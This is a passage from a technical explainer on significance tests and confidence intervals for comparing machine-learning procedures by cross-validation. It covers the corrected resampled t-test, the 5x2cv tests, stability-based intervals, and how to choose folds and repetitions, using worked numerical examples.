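so an analyst who knew $\rho$ could multiply $S^2$ by the bracket instead of by $1/J$. The fold results don't reveal $\rho$, and Nadeau and Bengio proved that no general unbiased estimate of the variance exists. They therefore put in a guess.

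To get it, they pretended that a model's error on a test example depends on the example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contained. Two random splits then have correlated results only because some examples land in both test sets. With $n$ examples in total and $n_{\text{test}}$ in each test set, any one example has probability $(n_{\text{test}}/n)^2$ of landing in both, so on average the test sets share $n_{\text{test}}^2/n$ examples. That is a fraction $n_{\text{test}}/n$ of each test set, and this fraction is the correlation. Putting it in for $\rho$ turns $\rho/(1-\rho)$ into $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the corrected statistic is

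$$t = \frac{\bar d}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}},$$

which the analyst compares with a t-distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom, as before. The correction costs no extra computation.

For the laboratory's ten folds, the bracketed term increases from 0.1 to 0.1 + 30/270 = 0.211. The standard error rises from 0.42 to 0.60 cells, $t$ falls from 2.88 to 1.98, and the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.08, so A's lead is no longer significant.

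Repetition makes the gap between the two tests much wider. Suppose five repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation give 50 differences in accuracy with mean 0.025 and standard deviation 0.040. The ordinary test gives

$$t = \frac{0.025}{0.040\sqrt{1/50}} = 4.42,$$

with a p-value below 0.0001. The corrected test gives

$$t = \frac{0.025}{0.040\sqrt{1/50 + 1/9}} = 1.73,$$

with a p-value of 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the lead changes from 1.4 to 3.6 points into −0.4 to 5.4 points.

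If the analyst kept adding repetitions and the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the ordinary $t$ would grow without limit, while the corrected $t$ would approach 0.025/(0.040 × 1/3), or about 1.9. An analyst can't reach significance with the corrected test just by adding repetitions, which seems right because they add no new cells.

#### How good is the guess?

The assumption is false for learning algorithms. Nadeau and Bengio call the approximation "gross" but defend it as better than setting $\rho$ to zero. They expected it to work best for simple models with plenty of data and for methods that barely react to small changes in the training set. They expected it to work less well for decision trees and for nearest-neighbor methods that use only a few neighbors.

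They also checked this guess about the correlation by generating 1,000 independent data sets per setting for three kinds of problem and measuring the correlation directly, which is impossible in a real application. With 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the guess is 0.1. The measured correlations between differences of two algorithms ran from about 0.05 to a little over 0.1, so the guess was usually conservative. It was less accurate for the error rate of a single algorithm, where the correlation reached about 0.17 for a decision tree trained on samples of 200 points.

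With 15 random splits and normally distributed differences, the corrected test's false positive rate would be about 2% instead of the nominal 5% if the true correlation were 0.05, and about 6% if it were 0.12. So for comparisons of two algorithms, at least on problems like these, the test seems to be slightly too conservative more often than too lenient.

Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for independent random splits, whose test sets overlap. The test sets of a single ten-fold cross-validation don't overlap, so on their assumption the fold differences would be uncorrelated and the ordinary test would be fine. The correlation within one cross-validation comes from the shared training data, which the derivation leaves out. The correction is therefore a rule of thumb for a single run of ten folds. The derivation fits repeated cross-validation much better, because the same examples are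 tested more than once.

The same paper offers a second method, the conservative Z test, which avoids guessing $\rho$. The analyst splits the data into two halves and runs a complete comparison on each. The halves share no data, so the two results are independent, and half the squared difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance for the smaller training sets. Nadeau and Bengio expect this variance to be larger than the variance for the full-size training sets, so the test errs toward caution. Averaging over about ten random halvings makes the estimate more stable but takes about ten times as much computation. The test's power was about equal to that of the corrected t-test, so most analysts have little reason to run the extra computation.

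### Five rounds of two-fold cross-validation

Dietterich had tried a different fix the year before. He looked at cases in which the ordinary test gave very high $t$ values and found that the main cause was the numerator, because the average difference over all the folds was sometimes far off. The denominator was only slightly too small. Replacing the average with the difference from a single fold gave a well-behaved statistic.

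This led him to the 5×2 cross-validation test. The analyst splits the data in half at random, trains both procedures on each half and tests them on the other, and does this five times. Repetition $i$ yields two differences, $d_i^{(1)}$ and $d_i^{(2)}$, with mean $\bar d_i$, and a variance estimate

$$s_i^2 = \big(d_i^{(1)} - \bar d_i\big)^2 + \big(d_i^{(2)} - \bar d_i\big)^2.$$

The test statistic is

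$$\tilde t = \frac{d_1^{(1)}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i^2}},$$

which approximately follows a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, so the 5% cut-off is 2.57. Two folds have the advantage that the two training sets share nothing. Dietterich settled on five repetitions by experiment. With fewer, the variance estimate was too noisy, and with more, the dependence between repetitions probably began to do damage.

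The numerator is odd because the analyst runs ten comparisons but uses only one of them to measure the difference. Suppose the five pairs of differences, in points of accuracy, are (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The sum of the $s_i^2$ is 18.5, so the denominator is 1.92. With 3 as the numerator, $\tilde t$ is 1.56, which is not significant. If the analyst had run the same splits but started with the third, the numerator would have been 5 and $\tilde t$ would have been 2.60, which is significant.

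Alpaydin, in *Combined 5x2cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, noticed this on real data. He compared a simple linear network with one that had a hidden layer on eight data sets, and found that the verdict could flip depending on which of the ten differences went into the numerator. His remedy uses all ten:

$$f = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(d_i^{(j)}\big)^2}{2\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i^2}.$$

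He compares $f$ with an F-distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, whose 5% cut-off is 4.74. In the example, $f$ is 73/37, or 1.97. The order of the runs no longer affects the result.

Alpaydin measured false positives by comparing two networks of identical design in 15 experiments of 1,000 runs each. In every experiment, both tests had false-positive rates below 4%, and the F version's rate was lower. The F version also had more power when the two classifiers were clearly different.

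The low false-positive rate is partly an accident of the algebra. The squares in the numerator contain the $s_i^2$ from the denominator, because $\big(d_i^{(1)}\big)^2+\big(d_i^{(2)}\big)^2 = s_i^2 + 2\bar d_i^2$. So

$$f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sum \bar d_i^2}{\sum s_i^2},$$

and the top and bottom are not independent, as a true F statistic requires. If all ten differences were independent and normal, $f$ would exceed 4.74 less than 2% of the time. If the five repetitions always gave the same mean, it would do so about 3% of the time. The test is stricter than its label, which is a forgivable fault.

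Nadeau and Bengio found a similar flaw in the original version, whose numerator, $d_1^{(1)}$, also appears in $s_1^2$. They suggest replacing it with $\sqrt{2}\,\bar d_1$, which is independent of $s_1^2$. Both versions also train on only half the data, which is harder to fix. The laboratory has 300 blood cells but would learn which procedure is better when trained on 150.

### How the tests performed in simulations

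Dietterich compared five tests on data sets of 300 examples in two stages. The first stage used the pairs of imaginary algorithms from the previous section, which are equally accurate overall but do better on different halves of the population. One algorithm might err on 5% of cases in the first half and 15% in the second, with the rates reversed for the other algorithm. He drew 1,000 data sets for each setting and counted how often each test gave a significant result.

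This stage was enough to rule out the resampled t-test, then the most popular test in machine learning. The test applies the ordinary t formula to about 30 random splits, typically with two thirds of the data for training. A sample of 300 will usually contain a few too many cases from one half of the population, and every new split repeats that imbalance. In the setting with a 10% average error rate, the correlation between two splits is only about 0.018, but by the variance formula that implies false positives about 11% of the time with 30 splits and about 24% with 100. Dietterich's simulated rates also rose with the number of splits, and he concluded that nobody should ever use the test.

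The second stage used real learning algorithms, because the simulated ones couldn't show the effect of overlapping training sets. He ran C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, and a nearest-neighbor classifier on an artificial problem, a letter-recognition task and a diabetes data set. To measure false positives he needed two algorithms with equal accuracy, so he made the better one worse. On the first two tasks he distorted the distances that the nearest-neighbor method uses, and on the third he added random errors to C4.5's predictions. He did this separately for each training-set size that the tests required, so that the comparison was fair to every test.

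| Test | Training runs per algorithm | False positives (5% target) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's | 1 | Never above target | Slightly below 5×2 |
| Difference of proportions, unpaired | 1 | Too many with imaginary algorithms, acceptable with real ones | Low |
| Resampled t, random splits | About 30 | Far too many | Not measured |
| Ordinary t, ten folds | 10 | Up to about twice the target | Highest |
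| 5×2 t | 10 | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar's |

The ordinary ten-fold test had a lower false-positive rate than the 15% in the earlier table. Dietterich measured the correlation between folds on the letter task and found it small but clearly above zero. A correlation of 0.04 would produce a false-positive rate of about 9%.

Dietterich (1998) recommended the 5×2 cross-validation test for algorithms that are fast enough to run ten times. He suggested the ordinary ten-fold test for people who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real difference. That could suit a screening study that will follow up every promising candidate with fresh data.

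All the tests with acceptable false-positive rates had low power, a weakness that gets less attention. On the letter task, they detected a true ten-point gap only about a third of the time. An analyst who finds no significant difference with 300 examples and a hard problem therefore learns very little.

Nadeau and Bengio repeated the letter-recognition comparison with their own tests included. They drew 300 letters at random from 20,000, did so 500 times, and used a 10% target. The ordinary t-test on 15 random splits found far too many differences, at a rate they called "ridiculously high". The corrected t-test and the conservative Z stayed at the target or barely above it. The 5×2 test had the least power, even compared with versions of the new tests that discarded 40% of the data. This makes sense because it measures the difference from a single fold, while the others average over 15 splits.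 Using more than 15 splits helped little.

This looks like a good reason to prefer the corrected t-test to the 5×2 test, but the evidence is limited. Dietterich's real-data experiments involved two algorithms and three data sets, and he called his conclusions tentative. Nadeau and Bengio added linear regression and some artificial problems with at most 2,000 examples. Neither paper tested large neural networks or procedures that tune their own settings.

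### Would a new random split give the same answer?

Two analysts can run the same test on the same data and reach different conclusions because they assigned the examples to folds differently. In *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, Bouckaert and Frank (2004) argue that, besides a low false-positive rate and high power, a test should have high replicability, meaning that its outcome doesn't depend strongly on how the data were randomly partitioned. They propose ways to measure replicability and compare several popular tests on standard algorithms and benchmark data sets.

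The problem is worst for borderline results. If the 50 differences with mean 0.025 and standard deviation 0.040 came from 50 independent random splits, each with a tenth of the data for testing, their mean would vary by about 0.0057 from one set of splits to another. The mean must be at least 0.029 to be significant at the 5% level in the corrected test. Rerunning the whole analysis on the same data with a different random seed would therefore give a significant result about three times in ten. Full cross-validation varies less, because each repetition tests every example exactly once, so no example can dominate by chance.

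In follow-up work, Bouckaert built an estimator of replicability, the chance that an outcome will recur under a new randomization, and found that replicability depends on both the test and the splits. He advised against sign tests, which count how many folds each procedure wins and ignore the margins, because their outcomes changed too often.

More repetitions make an analysis more replicable, and here they are worth the computing time. They reduce the uncertainty that comes from the split, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only these 300 cells. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*, repeated cross-validation shows how sensitive a score is to the partition but adds no new patients. If 30 people each contributed 20 segments of a brain recording, a claim about new patients rests on 30 independent units, however many times the analyst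 reshuffles the 600 segments. Baygin and colleagues also warn that repetition can make a bad design look trustworthy. If segments from the same person are in both the training and test sets of each split, every repetition will give the same inflated score.

### A protocol from drug discovery

Chemists who predict molecular properties have tried to agree on a standard routine for comparing methods. Ash and colleagues proposed one in 2025, and *The Tsetlin Machine* (Clarke, Cmelo and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. The routine repeats five-fold cross-validation five times, which gives 25 scores for each method. A repeated-measures analysis of variance then tests whether the methods differ at all, and Tukey's honestly significant difference test identifies which pairs differ, using a cut-off that allows for the number of pairs.

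Clarke and colleagues used the routine to compare the Tsetlin machine, a method that learns logical rules, with two established tree-based methods on five data sets of 2,294 to 3,672 molecules each. Because they were promoting the new method, they added explicit criteria for calling it better than, equivalent to or worse than the other two, which added ways for it to fail the comparison.

The repeated-measures analysis treats each of the 25 folds as if it were a person who had tried every method. Like a paired test, it removes the variation that all the methods share on a given fold. In its standard form, it also assumes that the folds are independent of one another. With only two methods, it is identical to the ordinary paired t-test, which makes the same faulty assumption.

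For 25 differences from five-fold cross-validation, the ordinary standard error is $0.20S$, and the corrected one is $S\sqrt{1/25+1/4}$, or $0.54S$. If the assumption behind the correction holds, the ordinary test would give a significant result more than 40% of the time when two methods are equally good. A lead of $1.5S$ is significant under both tests, but a lead of $0.5S$ is significant under the ordinary test and far from significant under the corrected one. Tukey's procedure doesn't fix this, because it corrects for comparing several pairs of methods and doesn't change the standard error.

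The routine is still useful because it gives every method the same splits, fixes the number of folds and repetitions in advance, and produces enough scores to show how much they vary. An analyst can apply the correction to each pair of methods afterward without rerunning the experiments.

### How the number of folds moves the p-value

Fixing those numbers in advance matters more than one might expect. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues searched the medical literature and found studies that used every number of folds from 2 to 10, and many that used more than 20. They wanted to know how much the number of folds affects the result of a test.

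They used three sets of brain scans to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, autistic people from controls, and boys from girls. In each training run, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and made two altered copies of it. They added a random vector to the coefficients of one copy and subtracted the same vector from those of the other, so neither had an advantage by design. They compared the copies with various numbers of folds and up to ten repetitions, and ran the whole process 100 times for each combination.

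With the ordinary t-test, the share of significant results depended heavily on the number of folds and repetitions. On the scans of boys and girls, it rose by 49 percentage points on average from one repetition to ten, and by 7 points from two folds to fifty. The corrected t-test gave more conservative p-values, but they also tended to fall as the number of folds and repetitions increased. Jafrasteh and colleagues conclude that the correction doesn't fundamentally solve the problem.

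That conclusion is too harsh, partly because the share of significant results in this experiment isn't a false-positive rate. Each comparison uses the same random vector in all its training runs, so adding the vector will usually give a slightly better or slightly worse classifier than subtracting it. The difference is real, even though nobody could have predicted its direction. Some of the significant results are therefore correct detections, and a test should make more of them with a better setup.

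The other reason is that the corrected test ought to become more sensitive with repetition. If errors depend only on the test example, as the correction assumes, one can work out the standard error that the test uses for $M$ repetitions of $K$-fold cross-validation. It is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{KM+K-1}{KM-1}}$$

times the standard error of a paired test on all the examples at once. For a single ten-fold run this factor is 1.45, and for ten repetitions it is 1.05. The true uncertainty is the same in both cases, so the single run is too strict, with a false-positive rate of about 1%, and repetition brings the rate up to about 4%. A single two-fold run is worse still, because it has only one degree of freedom and $t$ must exceed 12.7. Some dependence on the setup is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate that never passes 5%.

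Despite these objections, the practical warning still holds. Someone who wants to show that a new model is better can usually find a combination of folds, repetitions and test that supports the claim. Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five ordinary classifiers with one another, using 25 combinations of folds and repetitions and four tests, which gave 100 setups for each pair. On the scans of boys and girls, every pair differed significantly in at least one setup, and no pair did so in all 100.

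They recommend that researchers who have only one data set use McNemar's test or DeLong's test, which compares how well two models rank positive cases above negative ones. Both tests pool the predictions from all the folds, and their results changed less with the number of folds than those of the t-tests did. That stability doesn't show that the results are correct. Across the five classifiers, McNemar's test reported a difference in 44% of the setups, against 37% for the ordinary t-test, 33% for the corrected one and 30% for DeLong's, and with real classifiers nobody knows which of those differences were real. Pooling also treats predictions from ten different models as if one model had made them all.

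## Confidence intervals from all cross-validated errors

Cross-validation gives the blood-cell laboratory a prediction from each procedure for every one of its 300 cells. The t-tests reduce these predictions to ten differences, one per fold. The alternative is to keep all 300 results and treat them much like results on a held-out set. Pooling the results of ten different models does little harm when the models are nearly alike, and most of the theory behind the method concerns how alike they have to be.

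For each example $i$, let $h_i$ be B's loss minus A's loss, using the two models that did not train on that example. The loss can be any penalty on a single prediction, such as squared error, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With $\bar h$ for the mean of the $n$ differences and $s$ for their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

$$\bar h \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose A alone labeled 29 of the 300 cells correctly and B alone labeled 17 correctly. Then $\bar h$ is 0.04, $s$ is 0.39 and the standard error is 2.2 points, so the interval for A's four-point lead runs from −0.4 to 8.4 points. With right-or-wrong losses, this is almost the same calculation as McNemar's test on the pooled predictions, but unlike McNemar's test, it also works for other losses.

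A standard deviation can be estimated much more accurately from 300 numbers than from ten. An estimate from ten normally distributed fold differences is typically off by about 24%, and one from these 300 results by about 7%. The laboratory's fold differences happened to be close together, which is partly why the ordinary t-test gave a standard error of only 1.4 points.

Analysts have used normal intervals for cross-validated scores since at least the 1980s. In *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations*, Aki Vehtari (2020) wrote that there was surprisingly little theory on whether the normal approximation is valid, although his own software reports standard errors that people use to compute such intervals.

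### When the interval is valid

In 2020, Austern and Zhou proved a central limit theorem for cross-validated errors, even though these errors are not independent. The same year, Bayle, Bayle and colleagues proved another such theorem in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* and showed how to estimate the variance from the data, even for leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single example.

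Both results require stability, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the loss on a new example. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes the same idea in research on data privacy, where a procedure whose output barely depends on any one person's record reveals little about that person.

Bayle and colleagues used a measure called loss stability. Train on $n$ examples, train again with one of them swapped for a fresh one, and record the loss of each model on the same new example. From each loss, subtract that model's average loss over the whole population. The mean square of the difference between the two results is the loss stability, $\gamma$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the loss from one test example to another, after averaging over training sets. The interval is valid for large $n$ if

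$$r = \frac{n\gamma}{\sigma^2}$$

shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. For a comparison, the "loss" in this definition is the difference $h$ between the two procedures' losses.

The ratio comes from splitting each result into two parts. One part depends only on the test example, and since the examples are independent, the average of these parts has variance $\sigma^2/n$, which is exactly the variance the interval accounts for. The other part is a remainder that depends on the training set. Remainders from different folds are correlated because cell 5 helped train the model that labels cell 200, and vice versa. But each such pair can contribute only as much covariance as one training example can cause, which is at most $\gamma$. In total, the average remainder has a variance of no more than about $1.5\gamma$. The interval is sound if this is negligible beside $\sigma^2/n$, that is, if $r$ is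 small.

A model that predicts the mean of its training outcomes for every input easily satisfies this condition under squared-error loss. Swapping one of $m$ training examples changes the prediction by an amount on the order of $1/m$, so $\gamma$ is of order $1/m^2$. For normally distributed outcomes, $r$ is then about $4/m$, or 0.015 with 270 training examples. Decision trees are unstable, so they are not guaranteed to satisfy the condition.

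### Which performance the interval describes

The central limit theorem of Bayle and colleagues gives a confidence interval for the models that this particular cross-validation produced. Each of the ten pairs of models has a true performance gap, which one could measure with unlimited test cells, and the interval covers the average of the ten gaps. It doesn't cover the average gap over new training sets, which a developer of learning procedures wants to know.

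These two targets can be far apart, as the junk-mail example shows. If the company cross-validates procedure A on a single mailbox from the half where A works well, all ten training sets come from that mailbox, and the ten filters will probably all be about 97% accurate. More messages from the same customer would narrow the interval around 97%, although A's average over customers is 92%.

Austern and Zhou took the average over new training sets as their target, and their variance is correspondingly different. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, break it down by the two jobs each example does, since it tests one model and helps to train the others. For K-fold cross-validation with a reasonably stable procedure and large $n$, the variance of the estimate around the expected performance is approximately

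$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2c}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the testing variance defined earlier, $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the effect that a training example has on the model's expected performance, and $c$ is the covariance between an example's effect in testing and its effect in training. The pooled interval estimates only $\sigma^2/n$. Since $c$ can be negative, leaving out the other two terms can make the interval either too narrow or too wide for the procedure's performance.

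The omission is harmless for large $n$ in one common case, when a procedure chooses its model by minimizing a smooth loss and the analyst reports that same loss. Small changes in the model then hardly affect its expected performance, because the slope is zero at the minimum, and both training terms vanish. Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss is an example. If the analyst scores the same model by the Brier score, which is the squared error of a predicted probability, the terms generally don't vanish. Common procedures don't optimize accuracy directly either, so the laboratory can't assume that its interval is valid for the procedures. Luo and Barber's black-box limit for learning procedures applies to the expected performance and not to the average of the ten fitted models, so a valid interval for the fitted models can still exist.

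Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani asked how well cross-validation estimates the error of the final model, which the analyst trains on all the data and then uses. appliedAI's *Cross-validation* reproduces their result for linear regression. The cross-validated error is, in mean square, at least as close to the average error over repeated draws of the outcomes as it is to the final model's error. A cross-validation score is therefore closer to a measure of the training procedure than of the final model. In their simulation, the usual interval missed its target roughly one time in five, whichever of these errors they took as the target, which is about twice as often as a 90% interval should miss.

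They proposed a wider interval from a scheme that they call nested cross-validation. (The term usually means tuning inside each training part, which has a different purpose.) It measures the error of a cross-validated estimate directly, by trying cross-validation on part of the data and comparing the answer with the rest:

1. Hold out one fold, and run an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine.
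2. Train on all nine and compute the average loss on the held-out fold.
3. Square the gap between the two results, and subtract the sampling variance of the held-out average.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random splits, and average.

The subtraction works because the noise in the held-out average is independent of the error in the cross-validated estimate, so their variances add. Suppose the squared gap averages 0.0060 in the laboratory's case. The held-out average over 30 cells has a sampling variance of about 0.1517/30, or 0.0051, which leaves 0.0009 for the cross-validated estimate. After adjusting for the inner run's use of 270 cells instead of 300, the standard error is about 2.9 points instead of 2.2, and the interval for A's lead widens to roughly −1.7 to 9.7 points.

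This interval takes a lot of computation. With ten folds, one random split requires 55 different training runs per procedure. Because the result is a small difference between two larger noisy numbers, it needs many splits, and a hundred splits would require 5,500 runs. Bates and colleagues supported the interval mainly with simulations. In many of them, its coverage was approximately right while the usual interval's coverage was too low.

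### Choosing among many candidates

Often an analyst has fifty candidate models and no particular pair to compare, and usually picks the model with the lowest cross-validated error. In *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, Lei (2017) used a small example to show why this favors models that are too complicated.

Suppose the outcomes are pure noise around zero. One candidate always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction. The other predicts the mean of its training outcomes, which is always slightly worse. On a single split, the measured gap in squared error between them is

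$$\hat\mu^2 - 2\hat\mu\,\bar\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the training mean and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the mean of the test outcomes. The first term is the true gap, and the second is luck. If the analyst trains on 90% of the data, luck outweighs the true gap and the worse model wins about 45% of the time. Leave-one-out cross-validation still picks it about 16% of the time, however many examples there are. More data don't help, because the true gap shrinks as fast as the noise.

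Lei's remedy is to ask, for each candidate separately, whether the data rule it out as the best. In the simplest version, the analyst trains every candidate on one part of the data and tests them on the rest. For candidate $m$, the steps are as follows:

1. On each test example, subtract every rival's loss from the loss of $m$.
2. For each rival, divide the mean of these differences by its standard error.
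3. Take the largest of the results, $T$, which measures how badly the strongest rival beats $m$.
4. Center the differences at zero, multiply each test example's differences by a random normal number, and recompute the largest result. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of the recomputed values that exceed $T$.

The confidence set contains every candidate whose p-value is above the chosen level, say 5%.

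Step 4 estimates how large $T$ would be if no rival were really better, given how similar the candidates are. With 20 unrelated rivals, the largest of the 20 standardized differences exceeds 2.8 only 5% of the time, so the cut-off is 2.8. If the rivals are nearly identical, the test is close to a comparison with a single rival, and the cut-off falls toward 1.64. A standard correction for 20 comparisons would use 2.8 in both cases and keep too many weak candidates when the rivals are similar.

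The set contains the best fitted model with a probability of at least about 95%. This needs no further correction for the number of tests, because the best model is left out only if its own test wrongly rejects it. The analyst may choose any model in the set. Lei proved that, in classical linear regression, choosing the smallest one finds the right variables as the data grow, even with conventional splits such as five or ten folds, which ordinary cross-validation does not do.

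The version for K-fold cross-validation is harder to justify, because the examples that test one model also train the others. Lei later supplied theory for it in *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with Gaussian Comparison*, combining the stability argument with results on the maximum of many correlated averages. The theory allows more candidates than training examples, but it assumes stability, which is hardest to guarantee for candidates that differ only in a tuning setting.

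### Two stable procedures, one unstable comparison

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) proved in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that the comparison between A and B can be unstable even when A and B are both stable. All three had worked with Pierre Bayle on the 2020 central limit theorem, so they were objecting to an approach they had helped develop.

Their example is the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty $\lambda$ pulls every coefficient toward zero by roughly $\lambda/n$ and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The example compares a Lasso with penalty $\lambda$ to one with penalty $\lambda + 1$, where $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt n$, the size that cross-validation tends to choose in their simulations. It assumes that some of the true coefficients are zero, as Lasso users generally hope.

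For an input that really matters, both fits keep the coefficient, and their estimates of it differ by almost exactly $1/n$ whatever the training data. The difference between the two fits' losses on a test example is therefore also of order $1/n$, and its variance $\sigma^2$ is of order $1/n^2$.

For an input that doesn't matter, the unpenalized estimate is pure noise, of order $1/\sqrt n$, and so is the cut-off $\lambda/n$. If the estimate falls below the cut-off, both fits set the coefficient to zero and agree. If it lands above, they differ by $1/n$. Replacing one training example moves the estimate by about $1/n$, which carries it across the cut-off with a probability of about $1/\sqrt n$. When that happens, the difference between the fits jumps by up to $1/n$, as large as the whole difference that the analyst is trying to measure. The mean square of the jump is therefore about $1/n^2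 \times 1/\sqrt n$, and

$$r = \frac{n\gamma}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{n \cdot n^{-2.5}}{n^{-2}} = \sqrt n.$$

The comparison is stable in the ordinary sense, because $\gamma$ does go to zero quickly. The trouble is that $\sigma^2$ goes to zero almost as quickly, and the interval's width depends on $\sigma$. The rates for soft-thresholding, a simplified Lasso for which Bayle, Janson and Mackey worked out the mathematics first, and for ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, are:

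| | Variance $\sigma^2$ | Stability $\gamma$ | Ratio $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding fit | Constant | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |
| Two soft-thresholding fits, some true coefficients zero | $1/n^2$ | At least $1/n^{2.5}$ | At least $\sqrt n$ |
| Two soft-thresholding fits, no true coefficient zero | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^4$ | $1/n$ |
| Two ridge fits | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^4$ | $1/n$ |

The stability rates in the last two rows come from simulations. As the number of examples increases from 1,000 to 100,000, $r$ falls a hundredfold for a single fit and rises about tenfold for the unstable comparison.

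They tested how this affects coverage by running ten-fold cross-validation on simulated data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, repeating each setting 50,000 times. Intervals for the error of a single Lasso had close to nominal coverage, even at moderate sample sizes. Intervals for the difference between two Lassos had coverage far below nominal, even at the largest size. The shortfall remained when they used the true $\sigma$, so a better estimate of $\sigma$ would not fix it. Choosing $\lambda$ by a further cross-validation inside each fold led to the same conclusion.

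The data had a truly linear relationship, independent inputs and normal noise, so the failure is hard to blame on messy data. Sivula, Magnusson and Vehtari had found a related problem in Bayesian model comparison, where the normal approximation goes wrong when two models make very similar predictions.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey suggest a safe alternative: make a 97.5% interval for each procedure's error, then subtract opposite endpoints to get an interval for the difference. If the laboratory's A is right on 255 cells and B on 243, this gives −5.7 to 13.7 points for A's lead, more than twice as wide as the direct interval, because it ignores the pairing. In their simulations with two nearly identical fits, the safe interval was wider by several orders of magnitude, so it would almost never detect a difference.

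The proof depends on the two procedures converging on the same predictions, so that $\sigma^2$ vanishes. If A is a neural network and B a random forest, and they go on disagreeing about 15% of cells however much data they get, $\sigma^2$ stays near 0.15 and the individual stability of the two procedures is enough for the interval to be valid. The objection matters when comparing two settings of one procedure, or a method with a slightly modified copy of itself, as a good share of published comparisons do. The interval can still be valid for such comparisons, as ridge regression shows, but there is no simple way yet to check whether it is valid for a particular one. Bayle, Janson and Mackey leave open whether a large $r$ always ruins the interval.

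### How many folds, and which splits

The variance formula of O'Connell and Speiser is the leading part of an exact identity that holds at every sample size. The rest of the identity covers joint effects of examples, such as when two training examples together change a model more than the sum of their separate effects. The split design affects the identity only through how often each example, or group of examples, is used for training and for testing.

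The formula gives a reason to prefer K-fold cross-validation to repeated random splits. K-fold cross-validation tests every cell exactly once. With ten random splits that each hold out 10% for testing, about a third of the cells are never tested, and some are tested two or three times. If the training terms are negligible, this uneven testing makes the variance 1.9 times that of one ten-fold run, although both methods use ten training runs. Reducing the excess variance to 10% takes 90 random splits.

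The number of folds matters much less. Textbooks often warn that leave-one-out cross-validation has a high variance because its training sets are almost identical, so that its errors are highly correlated. O'Connell and Speiser show that this reasoning is misleading. More folds mean more overlap between training sets, but each example's share of all the training stays at $1/n$, and the covariances add up to the same total for every K. To first order, the variance doesn't depend on K at all, provided that the procedure depends only on its own training set. (A ridge penalty set in proportion to the full sample size breaks this condition.)

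Because of the smaller terms, the variance is usually lower with more folds. For the model that predicts the training mean, with 300 normally distributed outcomes, the variance is about 0.6% higher with five folds than with leave-one-out, and about 0.2% higher with ten. These differences are too small to matter when choosing K. They can be larger when each prediction depends on only a few training examples, as with nearest neighbors. For some procedures, the variance is higher with more folds, though O'Connell and Speiser regard such procedures as unusual.

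Repetition reduces the variance due to the split, or split noise, but not the sampling variance due to the limited data. For $R$ repetitions of K-fold cross-validation, the total is

$$\text{sampling variance} + \frac{\text{split noise}}{R}.$$

For stable procedures, the split noise is small after one run of cross-validation. O'Connell and Speiser conclude that, under fairly ordinary conditions, an analyst who can train 50 models should run 50-fold cross-validation once rather than 10-fold cross-validation five times. With a larger K, each model also trains on nearly as much data as the final model will, which reduces bias.

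McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, argue instead that the best size for the test fold depends on the data and the model, and that a conventional choice such as five folds makes an unstated assumption about how noisy the outcomes are. In their method, the analyst supplies a value for the noise. The method then estimates the loss at several fold sizes, adds a bound on the uncertainty of that loss, and picks the size with the lowest total. But their bound describes a test on one fold, and a fold of 30 cells gives a less reliable test than one of 60. The pooled interval uses all 300 cells whatever the number of folds, so O'Connell and Speiser's result is the one that applies to it.

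The advice to use many folds has an exception for the AUC, a common measure in medicine. The AUC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model gives the sick patient the higher score. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only patients in the same fold, so with more folds it uses fewer of the possible pairs, and the split noise grows. O'Connell and Speiser recommend a paired form, which holds out two folds at a time and so compares every sick patient with every healthy one.

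## Repeating the whole experiment and estimating the size of the difference

The blood-cell laboratory can compute all of these tests and intervals from one cross-validation on one data set, usually with hyperparameters tuned once. A small p-value from that run is evidence that A's lead isn't due to luck, but the laboratory can't tell from it how large the lead is, how often a colleague repeating the work would see it, or whether it would appear on other kinds of cells. Researchers who want to know those things rerun the whole experiment with new splits, new random seeds and a new hyperparameter search each time, then report how large the gain is and how reliably it appears.

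### What a full rerun costs

Bouthillier and colleagues based their case for repetition on measurements of each source of variation. For each source inside training, they ran 200 trainings, changing only that source. They found that resampling the data had a large effect, and that the order of the training examples mattered about as much as the network's starting weights. The effects overlap, so they can't be added up to get the total.

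On the three classification tasks, resampling the data produced about as much spread in the results as the random choice of test examples alone would. For a model with 90% accuracy and 500 test examples, that choice gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The benchmark variance was also about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

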